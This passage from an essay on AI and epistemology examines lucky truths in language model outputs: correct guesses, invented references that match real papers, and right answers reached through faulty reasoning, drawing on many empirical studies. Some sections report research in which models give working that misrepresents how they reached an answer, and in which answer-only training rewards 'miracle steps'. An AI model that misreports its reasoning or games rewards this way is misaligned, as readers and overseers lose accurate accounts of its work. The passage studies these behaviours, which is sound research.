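These scores understate how well the method detects guessing. If a model guesses a date and happens to be right, high entropy correctly indicates a guess, but the scoring counts it as a false alarm because the answer is true. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. A reader who saw only the correct answer would have a true belief from a process that could just as well have produced a false one.

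A more recent paper in this line of work, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, describes confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge and treats incompatible answers across samples as a sign of it. Unlike Farquhar and colleagues' definition, this description includes the lucky guess about the date.

Varying answers do not always indicate a blind guess. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some sampled answers gave a television service's launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. Their method put these in different groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and over ten trials it answered two or three. The correct answer is one, and the question contains all the information needed. They attribute such errors partly to models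 processing text in chunks instead of letters. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that high semantic entropy shows uncertainty but not its cause.

Identical answers don't show that the model recalled a fact either. Suppose it assigns almost equal probabilities to the schoolteacher's possible birthdays, with 3 June very slightly ahead. If the software always picks the most likely token, it will return 3 June every time. Training might also have given one date a very high probability for reasons unrelated to the teacher, and the model would then repeat that date even with random sampling. In both cases the answer is still a guess, because no information about the birth explains it.

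Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and fifteen randomly sampled ones, and called an error self-consistent if all sixteen meant the same thing. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, which is roughly chance or worse. Larger models made fewer of the varying errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

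Some of these errors may be misconceptions the models learned from their training data rather than confabulations in the sense used here, and Tan and colleagues do not determine the causes. Their results still show that repetition is weak evidence of recall. A consistent guess that happened to be true would be even harder to detect, because it would pass both the sampling test and a check against the answer key.

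Other work reports the same limitation. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that hallucinations generally had higher entropy than correct answers, but that the two overlapped where models were confident and wrong. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) explains that entropy measures a model's confidence in its answer, not whether the answer is true, and that the signal is reversed on questions about citations.

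Asking a second model can help. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. At least for that pair of models, this qualifies Magnus's view that asking several chatbots adds little, although two models trained on similar text could still share a mistake.

Rephrasing the question is another option. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) treats knowledge as accessible if the model answers correctly under at least one of the tested conditions. (It reserves "confabulation" for errors that recur under every phrasing, almost the reverse of Farquhar and colleagues' usage.) One correct answer is too low a standard when there are few possible answers. A model guessing blindly among four answers has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts. For birthdays the chance is under 3%, so a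 correct date would be much better evidence of knowledge.

### How many correct answers are lucky

Suppose a model recalls an answer to 80% of the questions it receives, and 99% of these answers are right. It guesses blindly on the other 20%, choosing among n equally likely options. Recalled answers that are correct then make up 0.80 × 0.99 = 79.2% of all answers, and lucky guesses make up 20%/n. The share of correct answers that are lucky is therefore

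(0.20/n) / (0.792 + 0.20/n)

The last column below shows the result if the system draws a second answer and abstains when the two differ, assuming that recalled answers always repeat. A lucky guess passes this check only if the second draw gives the same answer, so its numerator is 0.20/n².

| Options | Chance that a blind guess is right | Lucky share of correct answers | Lucky share after a second draw |
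|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 0.27% | 0.07% | 0.0002% |
| 4 | 25% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 50% | 11.2% | 5.9% |

Correct guesses are thus very rare for dates. In a million questions about birthdays, this model would recall the correct answer 792,000 times, guess 200,000 times, and guess correctly about 548 times. With yes-or-no questions, however, about one in nine correct answers would be a lucky guess.

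The pattern holds under other assumptions, though the figures change. If the model could recall answers to only 20% of the questions, lucky guesses would be 1.1% of its correct answers about birthdays but 67% of its correct yes-or-no answers. Lucky truths are therefore common only when there are few options. Vague answers reduce the number of options, so "sometime in autumn" has about a one in four chance of being right about an unknown birthday.

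Repeated sampling works least well on the questions where lucky answers are most common. Two blind guesses at a date almost never match, but two blind guesses at a yes-or-no question match half the time. Ten blind guesses at a yes-or-no question would all agree only once in 512 cases, so taking more samples helps unless the model leans towards one answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a two-answer check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The paper's scores imply that the check reduced errors from 28–47% of questions to 9–20%. It also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so ranking models by accuracy discourages developers from using it.

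Some of the correct answers lost in this way were probably lucky guesses, and losing those makes the system more trustworthy. Others may have been facts that the model recalled unreliably, or answers that it wrongly flagged as inconsistent. The experiment does not distinguish between these cases, so the fall in accuracy does not measure how many of the lost answers were lucky guesses.

### Informed guesses and the Blue Bus case

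A language model's guesses are often better than chance. Suppose a user asks for the nationality of Marta Rossi, a potter who does not appear in the training data. The model has learned that most people called Rossi are Italian, so it answers "Italian", and she is. The training data support this answer only through a generalisation about the surname.

If such guesses are right 90% of the time and replace the blind guesses in the calculation above, they make up 18.5% of the model's correct answers. They are also hard to detect by sampling. A model that gives "Italian" a probability of 90% will repeat it in all ten draws about a third of the time, and a more confident model will do so more often. Informed guesses are therefore probably a much larger source of unsupported true answers than lucky guesses at dates.

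Such guesses resemble a standard example in the philosophy of law. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company operates 80% of the city's buses. A juror who concludes that a Blue Bus caused the crash will probably be right. But even if she is, most philosophers would deny that she knows it, because the company's share of the buses is not direct evidence about which bus was in this crash.

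Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that beliefs based on some machine learning systems are more like the juror's than like those in typical Gettier cases. Reading a clock is normally a reliable way to tell the time, but it fails when the clock happens to have stopped. A system that detects Covid-19 partly from the space above a patient's shoulders on an X-ray uses a method that itself depends on luck. A system can also look reliable simply because a disease is rare. If 2% of patients have the disease, a system that almost never reports it will usually be right, even if its output has little connection to who is ill.

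Vandenburgh extends the point to human sources, saying that we ought not to trust someone who routinely assumes that a person with a given job belongs to the social group most likely to hold it. Inferring Rossi's nationality from her surname is the same kind of reasoning, and the model would still have answered "Italian" if she had been Swiss.

Whether Helen is in a Gettier case depends on what she takes her evidence to be. If the answer includes a note that it is based only on the surname, she has the same kind of evidence as the juror. Zagzebski's recipe requires something to go wrong and a coincidence to put it right. That hasn't happened here, and nothing about the source is hidden from Helen. Her belief is true because the likely outcome occurred. She can know that Rossi is probably Italian, but she lacks evidence about Rossi herself, which is a different failure from a Gettier case.

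Now suppose there is no note, and Helen believes the chatbot recalled the answer because it recalled its previous answers about nationality. By bad luck, the model has no record of this potter, but by good luck, Rossi shares the nationality of most people with her surname. This is a Gettier case in which the model's statistical guess replaces the stopped clock.

One objection is that Helen may have no view about how the chatbot works. She may trust it only because it has usually been right, and some of the answers she checked may also have been informed guesses. Her evidence would then support trusting the chatbot's actual mixture of recall and inference, and it is less clear that anything has gone wrong. The verdict also becomes less certain as the inference improves. If 999 in 1,000 people with a surname shared a nationality, calling a correct answer lucky would seem odd, even though the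 model would still have no information about the individual.

Vandenburgh holds that we need knowledge before we can stop inquiring or act on a belief, so the court should look for a witness and not punish the company on the statistics alone. This seems too strict as a general rule, because people often reasonably act on probabilities. If Helen only wants to choose a language for greeting Rossi, the surname may be enough. If she is writing an entry for a biographical dictionary, she needs a source about Rossi. The note would correct any mistake Helen made about where the answer came from, but it would not give her the source she needs.

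## The invented reference that exists

Suppose the chatbot tells Helen that attendance at village schools fell at harvest time, and she asks for a paper on the subject. It gives her J. Ellis, "Harvest Work and School Attendance", *Journal of Village History*, 1994. The model has no information about such a paper and put the reference together from names, phrases and journal titles common in this kind of history. But J. Ellis did publish a paper with that title in that journal in 1994.

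If Helen has checked many of the chatbot's references and nearly all were real, her belief that this matching reference exists is justified but true only by coincidence, like her belief about the schoolteacher's birthday. A reference is more complicated than a birthday because it has several parts, each of which the model can recall or invent, and because Helen will usually draw conclusions from it about what the paper shows.

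### Matching field by field

The journal and year in a reference can be much easier to guess than the title. A small branch of history has only a few journals, and most of its papers may date from the last thirty years. Titles vary more, but some are still guessable. "Harvest Work and School Attendance" describes its topic in the plainest words, so a historian and a model could both arrive at it, but a model would almost never reproduce a title built on a pun by chance.

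Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that some paper has exactly the title the model composes. If there is such a paper, suppose the model has a 1 in 20 chance of naming its author, a 1 in 5 chance of naming its journal and a 1 in 10 chance of giving its year. If these three are independent, the chance that all four fields match is

1/100 × 1/20 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

The figures are made up, but with any similar figures, a complete match is far less likely to happen by accident than a match on the title alone, so it is much better evidence that the model recalled the paper.

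Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, examined 108,000 references from nine models and found that the models got author names wrong far more often than any other field. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict errors from a model's internal activity. A probe trained on one field did little better than chance on the others, so a model may have no single internal signal that marks a whole reference as invented.

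Published papers contain similar mixtures of right and wrong fields. In the conference paper *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) checked suspicious references in computing education papers from 2021 to early 2026. They confirmed that 30 had fabricated details, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. Thirteen appeared to be entirely invented, and 17 gave a real title with some or all of the authors wrong. One of the 17 cited "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" with the right conference and the right DOI, the code that identifies a publication, but credited it to three prominent researchers who had not written it.

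The title and DOI are unlikely to both match by chance, so the reference almost certainly drew on information about the real paper. A reader who trusted it could know that the paper exists and still have a false belief about who wrote it. A model might instead have information about the title of Ellis's paper but not its author, and output "Ellis" because the name is common in the field. Helen would then know that the paper exists, but her belief about its author would be a Gettier case.

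### Existence, support and truth

Helen may come to believe three propositions:

1. Ellis's paper exists.
2. The paper supports the claim that attendance fell at harvest time.
3. Attendance did fall at harvest time.

The paper cannot support the claim unless it exists, but otherwise these can come apart. A real paper may be about something else, and a paper can support a claim that is false. Luck can also affect one of them and not the others:

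| What happened | The paper exists | It supports the claim | Attendance fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recalled the claim and invented the reference. Ellis's paper exists but is about wages. | True by luck | False | True, from a reliable source |
| The model recalled the claim, and recalled the reference from a bibliography that did not describe the paper's contents. The paper happens to support the claim. | True, from a reliable source | True by luck | True, from a reliable source |
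| The model recalled the paper and its conclusion. Ellis had misread the school registers, but attendance fell anyway. | True, from a reliable source | True, from a reliable source | True by luck |

In the first row, whether Helen knows that attendance fell depends on why she believes it. If the chatbot's answer convinced her before she asked for a source, her belief has a reliable origin. If she was convinced only because a published paper seemed to confirm it, her belief rests on a paper about wages.

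Even when a reference exists, it often doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, asked ChatGPT 160 questions about farming and told it to give references. An agricultural scientist compared 50 existing references with what ChatGPT had claimed about them. Five fully supported the claims, six partly supported them and 39 gave no support. None of the five came with a fully correct answer. One was a journal article with very good evidence on how phosphorus affects carbon in the soil, but ChatGPT's answer didn't use that evidence and was wrong. But 18% of the answers whose references gave no support were fully correct.

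A reader of those answers who assumed that a paper supported the claim because it existed would have been fully right only one time in ten. If Helen finds Ellis's title in a library catalogue, she learns only that the paper exists. If she reads the paper, she can see whether it supports the claim. She can learn this even though she was sent to the paper by luck, just as she could learn from an encyclopedia she won in a raffle.

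### Four origins of a correct reference

The most ordinary explanation is that the model recalled the reference. If hundreds of papers cite Ellis, the reference appears hundreds of times in the model's training data, and the model can reproduce it. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 gave the details of computer science papers almost word for word when the papers had more than about 1,000 citations. Helen's belief then has a reliable source, even if the citations around it are fabricated.

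An invented reference can also match a real paper by coincidence. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun et al., 2023) found that many invented titles were combinations of real ones. For example, "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" could combine a title about access control for grid computing with one about access control in cloud computing. Researchers also build titles from the standard phrases of their field, so a combined title will occasionally belong to a real paper.

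Coincidence is more likely where titles follow a rule. About 85% of the references that Zuccon and colleagues found to exist were Wikipedia pages. They note that ChatGPT's training data included Wikipedia, but also that its page titles are easy to guess from the topic. If a model cites a Wikipedia page called "Soil pH", the match is only weak evidence that the model recalled the page, because it may have just named the subject.

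A model may compose a reference from what it has learned about an author, which is a case between recall and coincidence. Suppose it has no record of "Harvest Work and School Attendance", but its training data show that Ellis writes about rural schooling, publishes in this journal and prefers short descriptive titles. Agrawal and colleagues saw this kind of association when GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. They asked it three times who the authors were, and each time it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*.

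This is an informed guess, and when such a guess matches a real paper, the match isn't pure chance. Ellis's habits led to the paper and, by shaping the training data, also led the model to the reference. A strong enough pattern can even support knowledge. Someone who has seen a society's annual report for every year from 1980 to 2005, and has no reason to think the society closed, can plausibly know that there was a report for 2006. Ellis's habits are much weaker evidence, because they make it likely that Ellis wrote something like this paper, but not that Ellis wrote this one. References composed in this way range from near coincidence to something close to ordinary inductive knowledge, with no obvious boundary between the two.

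Finally, a reference may appear correct only because people have copied it. Suppose Ellis never wrote the paper. A model invents the reference, several authors copy it without looking for the paper, and a database that builds its records from reference lists creates an entry for it. Helen searches for the title and finds the entry. She now has better grounds for believing the paper exists, but her belief is false, so this is not a Gettier case. A model trained on the papers that copied the reference could repeat it, as Google's AI Overview did with the April Fools' story about bees.

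Editors do not reliably stop such copying. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, followed 2,241 biology preprints containing references that matched no known publication. They estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

The fact-checking outlet SEE Check reported a hoax that spread in a similar way. The neuroscientist Almira Osmanović Thunström invented a disease called Bixonomania and wrote an absurd paper about it, stating in the first paragraph that the disease did not exist. Chatbots still began to present the disease as real, and researchers who probably relied on them cited it in a medical paper. This case differs because a person started it, not a confabulation, and because the paper existed even though the disease did not. But it shows how a false claim can seem to gain independent support when people and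 models repeat it.

### How often generated references exist

Early studies found very high rates of fabrication. Apart from the study that put farming questions to ChatGPT, the best known is Walters and Wilder's *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023). They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and searched for every reference. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors. Overall, about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were real and had no substantive errors.

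More recently, Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four academic fields and checked them against three databases. Another audit, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, used questions from clinical guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons and found relatively few fabrications, though fewer than half of the references were correct in every detail.

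| Study | Task | References | Share judged not to exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuccon and colleagues | Support answers about farming | 450 | 86% |
| Walters and Wilder | Write short literature reviews | 636 | 55% (GPT-3.5), 18% (GPT-4) |
| Agrawal and colleagues | List five titles on a computing topic | 1,000 per model | 47% (GPT-4) to 77% (Llama 2 13B) |
| Naser | Suggest references in four fields | 69,557 | 11% (GPT-5-mini) to 57% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
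| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | Support answers about orthopaedics | 2,736 | 7% |

The rows don't measure progress over time, because the tasks, subjects and standards for a match all differ. Even within a single study, *GhostCite* (2026), hallucination rates ranged from 14% to 95% across 13 models, according to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026).

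The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on how closely a reference must match a real paper. Naser scored each reference out of 100, giving 60% of the weight to the title and 20% each to the authors and the year, and counted scores of 80 or more as real. Lowering the threshold to 65 cut the highest hallucination rate from 57% to 24%. Most of the references between the two thresholds were probably real papers with distorted details, since a web check judged 71 out of a sample of 75 to be genuine. Some wrong references pass even the stricter threshold, because a reference with a perfect title, the right year and entirely wrong authors scores exactly 80.

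These rates also affect whether a reader can be in a Gettier case. If 86% of a chatbot's references are fabricated, a reader who knows this has no good reason to believe the next one is real, so if it happens to match a real paper, her belief is true but unjustified. At 7%, she may well be justified in believing that a cited paper exists. Models that fabricate fewer references should therefore produce fewer lucky matches, but a larger share of those matches could be Gettier cases.

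A model with web search can look up a real record instead of composing one, but it does not always use what it finds. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three models with web search the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers and asked for complete references. Only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, which the researchers take as evidence that the models still relied heavily on memory. A reader who sees that a model has searched the web has better grounds for trusting its reference, even if the model guessed the year.

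Web addresses have the same problem. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten systems that search the web before answering. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses the systems cited did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed.

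Fabricated references are much rarer in published work, where authors have had a chance to remove them. Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references failed to match any record even before language models were common, so the researchers counted only the increase over that earlier rate. They estimated that by August 2025, hallucinated references made up from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science working papers. Assuming the trend continued to December, they estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025 across four collections.

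Zhao and colleagues describe this as conservative, partly because they looked only for titles that don't exist. They would not have counted the 17 real titles with wrong authors that Denny and colleagues found. They also accepted a title as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented title could pass if enough authors had copied it.

### How many of the matches are accidental

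These rates don't show how many of the existing references a model produced by luck. If 90% of a model's references exist, the model may have recalled all of those, or it may have recalled most and invented a few that happen to exist. Searching for the papers can't distinguish these cases, because a search only shows whether a paper exists.

Citation counts suggest that most matches are recalled. In Naser's audit, the median number of citations for matched papers ranged from 359 to about 1,130, depending on the model, whereas the medians for the fields were between 50 and 100. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes large experiments in which Algaba and colleagues found the same preference for highly cited papers when models generate reference lists. If a model composed titles without information about particular papers, we would expect about half of its accidental matches to have fewer citations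 than the median for their field. Recall easily explains the preference, because famous papers appear often in the training data.

This argument is stronger against pure coincidence than against the model composing a reference from an author's habits, since models know most about the habits of prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues linked some of the names in hallucinated references to real researchers, who had 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. The argument also doesn't rule out that a minority of matches are accidental. If half of all accidental matches fall below the median for their field, the accidental share can be up to twice the share of matches below the median. For example, if 5% of a model's matches were below the median, up to 10% could be accidental.

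Repetition is also evidence of recall. Naser gave each model the same request three times. Of the references that appeared in at least two of the three answers, 88.9% existed, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared only once. Accidental matches are probably concentrated among the references that appeared only once, but so are obscure papers that the model recalls unreliably.

Agrawal and colleagues come closest to addressing the question directly. They define a hallucination as text with little or no grounding in the training data, which they distinguish from factual error. In a footnote, they describe a generated title that exists but is not in the training data, and say that they find such cases "quite rare". They give no figure, and their method could not have produced one, because they counted a title as grounded if Bing found an exact match for it. An invented title that happened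 to match a real one would therefore have counted as grounded too. They argue that titles are usually too specific to turn up on the web by chance. That is reasonable for long titles, but it assumes that such matches are rare without measuring them.

Agrawal and colleagues accept that they cannot tell for certain which references are grounded without access to the training data. With a model whose training data are public, researchers could measure accidental matches more directly:

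1. Have the model generate references without web access.
2. Keep those that match a real paper in every field.
3. Search the training data for any mention of each paper, including in the reference lists of other papers.
4. Count the matches that the data never mention.

Some of the remaining matches would reflect the model's knowledge of an author's habits. To estimate how many were pure coincidence, researchers could shuffle the authors among the generated titles in each subject and count how many of the new combinations are real. If shuffled references matched almost as often as the model's own unmentioned ones, its knowledge of particular authors would explain few of the matches.

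The search would also miss some references that are correct by accident, because a model can fail to learn a paper that its training data mention once and then compose the same reference by luck. To find these, researchers could remove every mention of the paper, retrain the model and see how often it still produced the reference. If it did so as often as before, the mentions had not caused the model to produce it. Retraining a large model would be very expensive, but the test is feasible with a small one.

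## The right answer through wrong or unfaithful reasoning

Language models often show their working, and the answer can be right even when the working is wrong. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 may give the right answer after a few lines of faulty arithmetic. Sometimes the model derived the answer from those lines, and it is right by coincidence. At other times the model got the answer from elsewhere, such as its training data, and the lines give a false account of where it came from.

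### Cancelling errors and idle reasoning

Suppose Helen asks the chatbot for 17 × 24. It splits 24 into 20 and 4, gives 17 × 20 as 350 and 17 × 4 as 58, and adds them to get 408. The method is sound, but the products should be 340 and 68. The chatbot's first product is ten too high and its second is ten too low, so the errors cancel and the total is correct. If the chatbot reached 408 by adding these numbers, it was lucky, because the first error alone would have given 418 and the second alone 398.

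Now suppose Helen asks for 12 × 12. The answer appears in many multiplication tables in the training data, so the model would produce 144 whatever it had written before. It still shows its working, giving 12 × 10 as 130 and 12 × 2 as 14, which add up to 144. These products are also wrong by ten in opposite directions, but this time the model recalled the answer without using them, so the working Helen sees is a false explanation of how it got 144.

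The two answers look alike, but an experimenter could tell them apart by changing a step and letting the model continue. If the experimenter replaces 58 with 68, a model that is adding its products will give 418. If the experimenter replaces 14 with 24, a model that is recalling the answer will still give 144, not 154. Mixed cases are also possible, since a model might be likely to answer 408 from memory and become more likely to do so after writing 350 and 58.

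Independent errors rarely cancel. Suppose a model gets each of the two products wrong 10% of the time, always by ten, and is as likely to go too high as too low. It gets both products right 81% of the time and makes two errors that cancel 0.5% of the time, so about one in 160 of its correct totals is correct by luck. If it gets each product wrong half the time, one in three is. Cancelling errors are therefore mainly a problem with models that are bad at arithmetic. When a model that is good at arithmetic writes faulty steps that still add up to the right answer, it more likely recalled the answer from memory. It may even have written 14 because that was the number it needed to get from 130 to 144.

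An answer may lack a good source even when the stated reasoning is idle. A model could correctly guess the schoolteacher's birthday and then describe a search of the parish register that never took place. The description would be idle, but the date would be right only by luck.

### Readers who use the steps and readers who skip them

Helen has checked many of the chatbot's calculations and found them correct, so she skips the working and reads only the total. Tom has had the same experience with the chatbot, but he reads the working. He accepts the two products without checking them, adds them himself and believes the total because of his own addition.

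| | Cancelling errors (408) | Idle reasoning (144) |
|---|---|---|
| Helen relies on the chatbot's record | Gettier case | Knows the answer |
| Tom relies on the steps | Gettier case | Doubtful |

Neither Helen nor Tom knows that 17 × 24 is 408, because both rely on an answer that is right only because two errors happened to cancel out. Their cases differ for 12 × 12. Helen trusts a reliable source that recalled the answer in the usual way, and she doesn't rely on its false working. Tom believes that the answer is 144 because he believes that 12 × 10 is 130. A reliable process produced the number he reached, but whether he knows the answer depends on whether knowledge can rest on false premises.

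Epistemologists call the connection between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the basing relation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) illustrates it with a student who gives the correct answer while ignoring the teacher's sound explanation. The student doesn't know the answer, because the student doesn't use the good reason available. Similarly, a bad reason on the screen doesn't undermine Helen's belief if she doesn't base her belief on it.

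Many readers probably fall between Helen and Tom. They don't follow the steps, but they would trust the answer less without them. Their reason is true, since the model did show its working, but it is weak if faulty working often accompanies right answers.

Chacón Sartori draws on a distinction in epistemology between knowing that something is so and understanding why. If Helen glances back at the faulty working for 12 × 12 and accepts it, she still knows the answer but is mistaken about why it is right. To know why, she would need a correct explanation and good grounds for believing it.

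A model can recall an answer but get the explanation right only by luck. Suppose it correctly recalls that a drug lowers blood pressure, then confabulates an account of how the drug works that happens to be true. If a user has good reason to trust the model on such matters and believes both claims, she knows that the drug lowers blood pressure, but her belief about how it does so is a Gettier case.

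The difference matters most when someone reuses the explanation. Helen can safely use 144, but Tom has learned that 12 × 10 is 130 and will make a mistake the next time he uses it.

### How often right answers come with flawed steps

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, examined 10,734 written solutions from three small models with seven or eight billion parameters each. The models answered school mathematics problems, school science questions, and questions that require facts from several encyclopedia articles. Three other language models scored every step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and Advani counted a solution as flawed if its steps averaged less than 0.8. The table gives the share of correct answers whose reasoning was flawed by this standard.

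| Questions | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 46% | 47% | 61% |
| Mathematics | 44% | 59% | 63% |
| Several articles | 61% | 59% | 84% |
| Average | 50% | 55% | 69% |

These figures show that a right answer from a small model is poor evidence of sound working. They do not show how many answers were right by luck, because the score does not measure whether the answer depended on a flawed step. A solution with one wrong step in four averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, even if the answer did not depend on that step. One wrong step in five gives 0.8, so the solution passes even if the answer depended entirely on the error. Helen's two multiplications would both score 0.33, although only one of the answers was right by accident.

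The scores also depend on the judges. Their agreement on a sample of 500 steps was 0.657, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Advani calls this substantial, but it leaves room for error, and the judges may share some biases.

Advani's own example is hard to classify. Asked for 15% of 80, a model multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The answer is right, but the multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16. These could be two errors that cancel, but the wrong product is exactly the answer to the original question, which suggests that the model didn't get it from the multiplication.

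In Advani's experiments, asking the model to critique or verify its reasoning, as a reader like Tom might do to catch such errors, lowered the scores in 78% of the conditions. Advani suggests that models this small only produce text that resembles a review, without really reviewing their steps. This may not apply to larger models. Supplying a text known to contain the relevant facts helped much more, especially on the questions that drew on several articles.

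Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, gave ten models a set of passages and a question, and told them to reason only from the passages. Human annotators then judged 2,044 steps in 437 of the solutions. Of the solutions with at least one "unfaithful" step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer.

A reasoning step is "unfaithful" in this sense if the passages do not support it. This differs from misrepresenting how the model reached its answer. A model can accurately report what led to its answer and still make claims the passages don't support. It can also cite the passages correctly in steps that played no part in producing the answer.

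The 49.5% also differs from Advani's figures because it is the share of solutions with an unsupported step that were right, whereas Advani measured the share of right answers that had flawed steps. Suppose that 60 solutions in 100 contain an unsupported step, and 30 of these are right, along with 36 of the other 40. Then 45% of the right answers contain an unsupported step. If only 10 in 100 contain one, and 5 of these are right, along with 81 of the other 90, the figure is about 6%. A user who sees a right answer needs to know the share of right answers that contain an unsupported step, which depends on how common such steps are.

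The test solutions are not typical in this respect, because Pham and colleagues chose ones on which three model judges had disagreed, to make the test difficult. The human labels are more reliable than Advani's, with an agreement of 0.82 on a similar scale.

### Whether the model could answer without reasoning

If a model can give the right answer without any working, the faulty steps it writes may play no part in producing that answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, using a small model they had trained on mathematics problems. The training rewarded the model only for correct final answers, whatever the working, so it encouraged faulty solutions that ended correctly as much as sound ones.

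A Miracle Step is a sudden jump to the correct result from working that does not lead to it. In one example, a model sets up a wrong equation and solves it to get x = −827. On the next line it writes x = 73, which is correct but did not come from the equation.

To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model give only a final answer and listed the 64 answers it gave the highest probability. The correct answer was on the list for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the problem set. It was on the list for 83% of the problems where the model had produced Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of those where it had reached the right answer through other kinds of faulty working.

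They suggest that the model had memorised many of the answers from its training data. They doubt that the problems were easy, since the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition problems on a single attempt, even with reasoning. The model also could not often have guessed the right answer blindly. Answers in one competition, the AIME, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random list of 64 would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

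The model had some information about the answers, but including the right one among 64 candidates is weak evidence of recall. For a problem whose answer is 809, the list also included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like an informed guess than a memory of the solution. Mang and colleagues accept that the link to memorisation is only a correlation. Their test supports the view that the model didn't need the steps to reach many of these answers, but it doesn't settle whether the model remembered or guessed them. A reader who relied on the model's record would know the answer only if it came from memory.

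Rewarding only the final answer also makes luck look like ability when a model has many attempts. Mang and colleagues' figures imply that, with 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem, the same model reached the right answer at least once on 57.9% of the problems, but did so with sound reasoning, as judged by another language model, on only 26.7%. A program that picked a number from 0 to 999 at random each time would, on average, succeed on about 64%.

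When they instead rewarded the model's working, using a marking scheme for each problem, the share of problems it solved with sound reasoning rose to 62.6%. Miracle Steps fell by 71% across their four problem sets. Pham and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained on answers alone. Their smallest model gave more right answers but took fewer supported steps. Adding a reward for supported steps improved both.

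*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning that four lightweight models wrote with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Including the answer improved the quality scores on one set of questions, but on school mathematics problems the scores stayed the same or changed by one or two points out of 100. A model can therefore have the right answer available and still write steps that are no better than those it writes without it, as idle reasoning requires.

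### Larger and newer models

Rates from small models may not hold for the systems most people use. In Pham and colleagues' test, the five freely available models with 7 to 14 billion parameters took unsupported steps 43.7% of the time, and the three with 27 to 35 billion did so 23.8% of the time. Among the commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash did so 30.8% of the time and the older GPT-4o-mini did so 58.1% of the time.

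Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems, asking each model once per problem. Human annotators checked the working.

| Model | Right answers with faulty working |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 of 29 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 (48%) |

These percentages are not estimates for ordinary use, because Mang and colleagues chose only problems that their small model had sometimes answered correctly but never with sound working. This selection favours problems where a shortcut can give the right answer. They also note that o4-mini wrote very brief solutions, which may have raised its figure because the annotators couldn't see every step. Newer models have since replaced all four.

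Many of the faults were gaps in a proof rather than false steps. One problem placed two rectangles along a line, and every model overlooked some of the possible orders of the corners. In another, GPT-5 simplified an equation without considering whether a denominator could be zero. An examiner would take marks off for such a gap, but a person who solved the problem the same way might still know the answer.

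### A faster program with the wrong explanation

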